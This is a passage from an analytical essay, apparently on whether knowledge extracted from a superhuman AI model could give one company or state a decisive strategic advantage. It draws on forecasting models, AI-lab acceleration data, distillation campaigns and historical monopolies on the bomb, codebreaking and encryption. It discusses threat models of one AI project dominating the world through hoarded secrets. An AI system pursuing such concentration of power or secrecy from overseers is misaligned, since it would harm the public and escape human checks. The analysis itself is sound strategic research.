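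These arguments are strong where power comes from economic growth, and much weaker where it comes from codebreaking or weapons. The ability to break a code is useful even if it never spreads through an economy, and whoever has it would prefer that it didn't spread. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. In a later piece, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say that they used slow diffusion to argue about effects on jobs, and addressed misuse with a separate argument about resilience. Their essay is therefore not evidence that secret knowledge cannot produce military power.

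The central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This claim needs some care when applied to microscope AI, because under a study-only strategy nobody deploys the model, yet people still use what they learned from it. The benefits and risks then come when people use the insight, which may happen in a private office.

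The blogger oliviahelens rejects the comparison with electricity altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is fair, but it leaves open when the effects would stop being gradual, and building permits might still delay a new kind of technology.

### Skill that nobody has written down

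Even a complete set of instructions may not be enough to reproduce a technology. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, and tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they have not written down and perhaps cannot. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi think nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge.

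In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

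The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium amid the devastation of the war, so its case does not isolate the effect of missing skill. Britain is perhaps better evidence, because it took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to build it, even though several British scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their enormous computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time.

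Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* gives evidence on the other side. It describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons produced a credible bomb design on paper from public information. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. But a paper design leaves most of the work undone. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in a CIA journal, gives an incomplete list of requirements that includes nuclear material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, institutions able to run a huge construction project and somewhere to test the result.

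AI might supply some of the missing skill. Unlike Fuchs's description, a model can answer questions, examine a failed result and suggest what went wrong, then do the same after the next attempt. Models also learn more from examples than from rules, so they may pick up some skills that nobody has written down.

This is most plausible in work that leaves a detailed digital record, such as programming. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organisations know is not written down in a form a model could passively learn from. Physical work is harder still. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI systems for research, says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work involving animals is much harder to automate. Automated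 laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, which favours actors that are already rich.

Anyone who hopes to stay with microscope AI can't rely on this reply, because using a model to coach engineers through each failure is internal deployment. People who only read the model's internals get something closer to Fuchs's description.

### Testing as the slow step

Scientists already seem to be getting more ideas from AI than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of 15 million Google Gemini interactions with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

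*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Nearly a quarter of all respondents named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output.

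A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, shows why faster thinking may not make a project much faster. If a task takes up a fraction p of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the project takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of its original time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of a 100-fold improvement in 5% of a project. The result is 0.95 + 0.0005, so the project still takes about 95% as long. If experiments made up 60% of the work, even instantaneous thinking could not cut the total by more than 40%.

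The problem is much smaller in fields where a computer can check the answer. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system. Hall says AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has barely affected experimental biology. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can complete the whole cycle digitally, although they may still run short of computing power and good data.

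The survey is decent evidence about how scientists work with current models. A random sample of 637 people would give the 41% a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The data are also self-reported, and the survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were.

It is much weaker evidence about a superhuman model, because such a model might offer better ideas as well as more of them. If one hypothesis in 50 is correct, a laboratory needs 50 tests on average to find a correct one. If a model raises that to one in two, the laboratory needs only two tests, though each takes just as long. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the related argument that AI can help design a more informative next experiment because it can compare a hypothesis with far more past results than any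 person could.

Records of how people use AI have the same limitation. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers over half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Neither study can show what a laboratory would do with a model that understood its subject better than any person does.

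Still, some tests would remain slow however much knowledge was extracted from the model. In clinical trials, patients take time to get better or worse, and regulators require evidence of those outcomes. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. An actor with many secret hypotheses might therefore have less of an advantage than one with fewer hypotheses and more laboratories.

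### How much else each kind of insight needs

The table lists kinds of insight roughly in order of how much they need beyond computers, from least to most. The order is a judgement based on the chains above, and individual cases will differ.

| Insight | What else it takes | Slowest step | Who may already have the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better way to train AI | Computing power, engineers | Training the next model | A frontier AI company |
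| A code-breaking method for ordinary computers | Encrypted messages, analysts | Obtaining useful messages | An intelligence service |
| A prediction about a market | Capital, access to the market | Waiting for the price to move | An investment firm or a rich AI company |
| A political plan | Authority, loyal people | Getting others to act | A government or large party |
| A disease marker or drug target | Samples, laboratories, trials, approval | Clinical testing | A large drug company |
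| A new sensor, weapon or energy source | Materials, factories, sites, trained crews | Building and introducing it | A major state |

The company that owns a frontier model often can't make full use of the knowledge extracted from it alone. It is well placed to use a new training method, but it would probably need an intelligence service to get much from a way to break a code, and it would need a partner to run trials if it found a drug target. Each partner would have to learn at least part of the secret. A government that controlled both a frontier model and an intelligence service could use the code-breaking method without sharing it with an outside partner.

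## How long does a lead in secret knowledge last?

A secret training method stops being an advantage once other companies have it. Some insights take weeks to use and others take decades, so the power a secret brings depends partly on how long its owner can stay ahead. Nobody has measured how long such a lead lasts for knowledge extracted from a model, but there is now a fair amount of evidence about how quickly AI companies catch up with one another.

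### Thirty years of progress in three

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead of months might be enough for one project to dominate the world. He was answering people who expect AI to develop as the Industrial Revolution did, through many firms and countries at once, so that no project gets far ahead. He made this argument while accepting the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

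He starts from the view that 30 years has been a very long time in warfare since industrialisation. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. A great power that got 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered them. If progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years' worth takes 3 years. If it runs 100 times faster, that takes less than four months.

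Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how a project could get that far ahead. In the model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, but only the discoverer can use the hoarded ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most innovations in total, even if its rivals together discover far more.

He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than research speed, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He also thought investors or a parent company could fund a project for about five years, and noted that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He put the chance that a single project would become able to dominate at 30% or more.

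In the scenario he sketches, the leading companies "go quiet", and the leader's one-year head start shrinks to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At Christiano's forecast of 10 to 100 times the old speed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the scenario requires progress about three times faster than he forecast.

### Ideas and time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful ideas one project has that its rival lacks. A clock-time lead is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position.

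Suppose the leader has 120 ideas and its rival has 100, and each project's stock grows by 10% a year because old ideas help it find new ones. If growth is continuous, the rival needs T years to reach 120:

100 × e^(0.1T) = 120, so T = ln(1.2)/0.1 ≈ 1.8 years

As long as each project's growth depends only on its own stock of ideas, the clock-time lead stays at 1.8 years while the idea lead grows. After ten years the leader has 326 ideas and the rival 272, so the gap has widened from 20 to 54. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

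If something speeds up both projects tenfold, such as an AI tool that both can buy, each stock grows at a rate of 100% a year. The clock-time lead falls to ln(1.2)/1, or about 0.18 years (2.2 months). The leader still has all its secrets, but the rival needs only a tenth of the time to acquire the same knowledge.

Public research also shortens the lead. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from published work, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. Suppose that the leader's stock of ideas in the example still grows by 10% a year, that nine tenths of its new ideas are public and so available to its rival, and that each project privately adds 1% to its own stock. Over ten years, the lead in ideas rises from 20 to 22, but the lead in clock time falls from about 19 months to 8.

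This undermines the 2019 argument, because the fast progress that would make a short lead decisive also makes leads shorter. Being 30 years ahead at 10% growth means having about 20 times (e³) as many ideas as the rival, and so does being 3 years ahead at 100% growth. A leader with 20% more ideas is far short of that ratio, and a speed-up that everyone shares doesn't bring it any closer.

Kokotajlo still argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a period, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. He also thought a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began. The company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of having to fight one. He reports that Christiano found a decisive lead plausible for a major country but not for a company.

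One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the idea lead instead of the clock-time lead. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and knew of no data that would settle the question. If that power depends on the number of extra ideas, some of the original argument still holds, since that number does grow.

### How secrets run out

A leader also loses secrets when rivals rediscover them or learn them through leaks. As an illustration, with invented rates, suppose that rivals rediscover secrets at a rate r of 5% a month and obtain them through leaks at a rate ℓ of 3% a month. The share that is still secret after t months is

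S(t) = e^(−(r + ℓ)t)

After a year this is e^(−0.96), so about 38% of the secrets survive. The table shows how the result changes with the rates.

| Case | Rediscovery per month | Leaks per month | Still secret after a year | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | 5% | 3% | 38% | 8.7 months |
| No leaks at all | 5% | 0% | 55% | 13.9 months |
| Rivals work twice as fast | 10% | 3% | 21% | 5.3 months |
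| Rivals work ten times as fast | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.3 months |

Perfect security helps only partly, because rediscovery by rivals causes more of the loss than leaks do. Suppose a leader finds 10 new secrets a month and loses 8% of its stock each month, 5% to rediscovery and 3% to leaks. The stock levels off at 10/0.08 = 125 secrets, or 12.5 months' worth of discoveries. If everyone works ten times as fast and leaks stay at 3%, the leader finds 100 secrets a month but loses 53% of its stock, which levels off at 100/0.53, or about 189 secrets. That is more than before, but it amounts to less than two months' worth of discoveries.

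Some secrets are much harder to rediscover than others, so rivals would find the easy ones first, and a few might stay secret for years. A thief who copied a model's weights could also take many secrets at once.

If a secret has a 5% chance of being rediscovered each month, it lasts 20 months on average. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes faster cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies built similar models within months. These imitators already knew that the result was possible, so a secret that nobody suspects would probably last longer.

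### How far behind rivals are now

The gap between the leading closed models and the best open-weight (downloadable) models roughly indicates how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

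Other measures give longer gaps. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of a six-to-seven-month gap, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably more reliable.

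These figures all measure the backward gap, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Kokotajlo's clock-time lead is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present position. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates both for Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The estimated backward gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

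The analysis measures the forward gap from April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, to the date when Chinese models are projected to match it. The gap is about 8.6 months if Moonshot's own trend continues, and 11 months on the trend for China as a whole. The forward gap is longer because the Chinese companies' scores have been rising more slowly than Anthropic's. It is also much less certain, because it extends short trends into the future and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

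The length of a lead can also appear to vary by subject. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi-K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, which made his estimate look far too long. But Epoch AI's October figure for the gap in cyber, which takes another Chinese model as the best open one, is within Amodei's range.

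A nine-month lead also falls within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but that doesn't make it decisive. For nine months to be worth 30 years of industrial progress, technology overall would have to advance 40 times faster than it did during those 30 years. Factories and clinical trials haven't sped up nearly that much, though nine months may be enough for uses that need little besides computers.

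None of these gaps directly measures how long an extracted insight stays secret. Two models with the same score may have learned different things, and a weaker model might contain the one insight that matters. The gaps also leave out unreleased models, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its figure may be too low.

### Learning from a rival's model

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), describes billions of tokens taken from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it makes their development much faster and cheaper.

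They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. If Moonshot had no access to Fable before its launch, it collected and used this data within about five weeks. That is too short to train a model that large from scratch, so the data probably went into the last stages of training.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, describes a similarly fast response. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese firms. The accusations come from a rival government, and the counts come from a company with a commercial interest. SCSP also cautions that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that distillation narrowed it, because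 Chinese engineers have made real advances themselves.

Distillation probably helps companies a lot, but not enough to catch up with the leaders. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but many of the companies using it have about ten times less computing power than the leaders. Distillation requires a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

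A rival can distil only what appears in a model's outputs. If the model will state a scientific insight when asked the right question, any customer who buys access could obtain that insight. The outputs reveal much less about how the company trained the model. Releasing a model therefore endangers exclusive knowledge about the outside world more than exclusive knowledge about building AI.

### When AI does the research

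A speed-up shortens a lead if both sides share it, but lengthens the lead if only the leader has it. If the leader works s times as fast as its rival, its clock-time lead grows by s − 1 years every year. In the earlier example, a leader growing at 20% a year against a rival growing at 10% would extend its lead from 1.8 years to 6.8 in five years. A leader might get such a private speed-up by having its own models do its research.

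Anthropic says this has begun. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although more code need not mean proportionately more progress. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is only a rough guide.

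METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

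If rivals stayed at the old pace, an acceleration by a factor of 1.1 would add about five weeks to Anthropic's lead each year, and a factor of 2.9 would add almost two years. But rivals will probably speed up too, because they have their own models and many can pay to use Claude. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when several companies adopted reasoning models. A shared acceleration of that size would cut a lead of 1.8 calendar years to just under one. The important figure is therefore how much more AI speeds up the leader than its rivals, which METR's estimate doesn't measure.

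METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains direct evidence of hoarded knowledge. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that it has useful knowledge its rivals lack, and that even a description of this knowledge would help them.

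Secret research of this kind also weakens the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy, because less progress reaches everyone equally when leading companies make more of their discoveries in-house and publish fewer of them. Epoch AI expects that companies with more computing power could also widen their lead by running more of the best AI systems on their own research. Stealing an idea developed this way would not give a rival that computing power.

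### What changes when nobody else can use the model

A study-only strategy prevents rivals from distilling the model, since they never see its outputs. They also have no product to copy and may not know that such a model is possible. Epoch AI mentions a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. If secrecy removed that encouragement and halved the rediscovery rate in the decay model to 2.5% a month, 52% of the secrets would survive a year, up from 38%. Rivals would still rediscover some secrets, because they train their own models on much of the same public data and can study those.

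The effect on leaks is less clear. A company with no customers for a model has fewer outsiders to worry about, but its own researchers still know the findings and sometimes move to competitors. Acting on a finding may also reveal it.

Secrecy is expensive. The holder pays to train and study the model but earns nothing from customers, while a rival that sells access can spend the revenue on more computing power, which Epoch AI considers the biggest factor in who can compete. Kokotajlo expected investors to tolerate losses for several years, but his example was a loss of about a billion dollars a year. Leading companies will soon have individual data centres that cost tens of billions. A government could fund a secret model from taxes. A company could sell an older model while it studies the new one, so rivals could distil only the older one.

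A leader that uses only microscope AI also gives up the private speed-up from AI-led research. In the earlier example, if the rival lets its models do research and grows at 20% a year while the leader stays at 10%, the leader's 1.8-year lead disappears in ln(1.2)/(0.2 − 0.1), or 1.8 years. At the same growth rates, a coalition with a nine-month lead would lose it in nine months, which may be less time than Hubinger had in mind when he suggested that a strong leader could stay with microscopes. The coalition could keep its lead for longer by letting its model do research in-house, which would restore its speed and keep the outputs hidden, but this would be internal deployment rather than microscope AI.

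## What do earlier monopolies on knowledge show?

Governments have held exclusive knowledge before, and historians know how some of those monopolies ended. Kokotajlo used military history to guess how much advantage a 30-year lead would give, but he compared whole economies. Four cases in which a government tried to keep particular knowledge from its rivals are closer to the situation of someone who alone can extract knowledge from a model.

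### The American atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Michael Gordin, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, so the monopoly did not give the United States control of the world.

One reason is that there were very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives totals of 2 for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), defeating the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 400. The armed forces also did not have enough teams to assemble the bombs they had.

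The United States also had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that 22 bombers could carry them in 1947. Broiler, a war plan of that year, would have dropped 34 bombs on 24 cities, and some crews would have had to fly one-way missions. Its planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, about twice as many as existed in June 1948. They overestimated because the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bombs, hid the number of bombs from most of the officers who were supposed to plan their use.

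In 1948, the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had 250 army divisions, while the United States and Western Europe had fewer than 20. Bombing Soviet cities might not have stopped that army from taking Western Europe. President Truman also kept the 1950 defence budget to about half of what the services had asked for, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke a war.

Threats did not achieve much either. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling continued. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Byrnes turned to cooperation later that year after realising the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

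A more ruthless government might have gained more from the atomic monopoly by building bombs faster and being willing to use them first, so Truman's choices are only partial evidence about whether the monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage. But the stockpile became large only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

Soviet spies helped end the American atomic monopoly, but Gordin thinks shortages of uranium and industrial capacity held the Soviet Union back more than physics did. An American-run trust had secretly acquired 97% of the world's known uranium supply, and the war had wrecked Soviet industry. Stalin overcame these shortages by forcing the whole economy to serve the project and taking factories from Central and Eastern Europe.

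American insiders badly overestimated how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected it to take five. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information generally gave longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium supply and the state of Soviet industry, but did not allow for what Stalin would do about them. The owner of a secret AI method could similarly underestimate a determined rival.

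### The plan to share atomic knowledge

In January 1946, Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They did not think inspectors could police national bomb programmes, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity itself. Its plants would be spread across many countries so that no nation would gain much by seizing those on its territory.

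The Acheson–Lilienthal report divides the American atomic monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Under its plan, the United States would disclose some theory at the start, practical know-how later, and how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped nation up to a year of a five-year programme. The committee could accept this risk because a rival would still need years to build the plants. A country that disclosed a better way to train AI would not have that protection against a rival that already had enough computers.

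Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the Authority the sole right to research atomic explosives, because it must know more than anyone else to recognise misuse. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring all bombs to be destroyed within three months, and it kept the veto.

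The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, and that by mid-1946 the American government was continuing them only for propaganda.

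### Allied codebreaking

From June 1941, "Ultra" was the British name for intelligence obtained by breaking high-level enemy codes, including those of Germany's Enigma machines. Germany could have ended much of Britain's advantage by changing its ciphers. Britain had already suffered such a loss in the 1920s, when, according to Safekipedia's *Ultra (cryptography)*, Stanley Baldwin disclosed secret information and other countries changed their codes.

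The British therefore had to hide where their information came from. They attributed it to an invented master spy called Boniface, according to doc.surf's *Ultra cryptography*. *Enigma · Volume 12*, an unsigned online history, describes a rule against acting on Ultra unless the enemy could explain the action some other way. Before attacking a convoy, for example, the Allies could send a reconnaissance aircraft that the convoy's crew would see.

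A simple calculation shows how much difference a cover story can make. Suppose that acting on a message brings a gain G but has a probability q of exposing the source, whose future value is V. Acting is worthwhile only if

G > qV

In an invented example, if an attack has a 2% chance, q, of exposing a source that will eventually be worth 100 sunk convoys, sinking one convoy does not justify the risk. If an aircraft cuts q to 0.1%, the attack is worthwhile. The source would also have about a 95% chance of surviving 50 such attacks, compared with 36% at the higher risk. Anyone who secretly broke a rival's codes today would face the same choice. A secret training method is different, because it would stay useful even if rivals found out that it existed.

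*Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020) rejects the famous story that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to keep Ultra secret, so the story is poor evidence of how much the Allies would sacrifice for that secrecy.

Ultra stayed militarily valuable for longer than most secrets of its size because the enemy never made the changes that would have ended that value. Most of the public learned of it only in 1974, from a book by F. W. Winterbotham. John Campbell recounts in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Winterbotham had himself sworn wartime recruits to lifelong secrecy. The governments that used Ultra already had fleets, aircraft and armies to act on it.

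### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages generally had to share a secret key first. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described the possibility in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods.

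In the method now called RSA, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with another number, e. The sender converts the message into a number m and calculates

c = mᵉ mod n

which is the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The recipient recovers the message as m = cᵈ mod n, where d is a secret number chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who could split n into p and q could work out d, so the primes must be very large. The whole method fits in a few lines and needs only a computer.

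American researchers discovered public-key cryptography without any leak. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis conceived it, and a team at MIT announced RSA about four years after Cocks had found it. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until December 1997, as Schneier (1998) describes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, but it had lost exclusive knowledge long before then.

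GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its head start. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated to use the method, unsure that it was foolproof. Secrecy can only have made this harder to settle, since outside mathematicians could not try to break the method. It is also most useful to strangers, such as a shopper and an online shop, who could not use it while it was secret.

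Four to six years is much longer than the 20-month average in the earlier example of rediscovered secrets. But far fewer people worked on cryptography outside governments in 1970 than work on AI now. The case is also famous because outsiders did rediscover the method. If GCHQ has made other discoveries that nobody else has made since, historians can't count them.

### British machines and workers

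Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial skills at home. In 1718, Parliament passed a law to stop craftsmen from taking their trades abroad. It later banned exports of textile machinery, and by 1786 the bans also covered equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

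Much of the knowledge was in workers' memories and skills, so rivals hired the workers. John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent decades getting tools, samples and skilled men for the French government, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. Customs officers asked Mearbeck whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, and they laughed when he quoted a poet as saying that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it.

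Smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against being caught, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research. The summary adds that technical knowledge gradually moved from individual craftsmen into machines and blueprints, while the government was slow to adjust its controls. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained that the bans sacrificed the interests of domestic machine makers.

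Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843. The laws may still have slowed some competitors. Evidence of smuggling shows that people evaded them, but it doesn't show how much sooner France or the United States would have industrialised without them.

### A source of many secrets

None of these monopolies led to domination, and in each case secrecy made the knowledge harder for its owner to use. American officers made plans that relied on bombs that did not exist, the Allies had to arrange cover stories, GCHQ could not ask outsiders to test its method, and British engineers lost foreign customers. Four cases are too few to establish a general law, especially since historians can study only secrets that eventually came out. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the whole history of early atomic diplomacy as a single observation, which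 one large shock could have changed.

A superhuman model would differ from all four because it could supply many insights in many fields. Suppose that each insight has a 1% chance of giving its owner a major advantage before rivals catch up. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of N insights does so is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

This chance is 63% for 100 insights and 95% for 300. The chances for each insight would not really be independent, because many insights might need the same laboratory, and a rival with a similar model could find many of them at once. Still, an owner with hundreds of insights could choose those it already had the means to use, which GCHQ could not do with only one.

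The owner could also take more risks. If an enemy changed its ciphers, the owner might use the model to find another way in, so losing any one source would do less harm. In the calculation for Ultra, V would be smaller and more actions would be worthwhile. This would not apply if acting revealed the model itself, since V would then include everything the owner still hoped to learn from it.

Britain's industrial lead also covered many fields, but thousands of workers held the knowledge, and any of them could leave. A model's knowledge is stored in one set of weights, which is easier to guard but can be stolen all at once.

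Zaidi and Dafoe also note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, so a rival that starts late can eventually have enough. By contrast, they see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to its owner's power. Physical shortages would remain, however. The Americans of 1947 might have learned a faster way to produce plutonium from a model, but they would still have had to build the reactors.

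## What have companies done with results that no one else had?

In 2026, three companies each had something that no one else had: OpenAI had solutions to famous open problems in mathematics, Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Google DeepMind had found two weaknesses in an old form of encryption. These results came from the models' answers and from work the models did inside the companies, not from microscope AI, which involves reading knowledge from a model's internals. They are still the best evidence so far of what the owners of frontier models do when they have an advantage over others.

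### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

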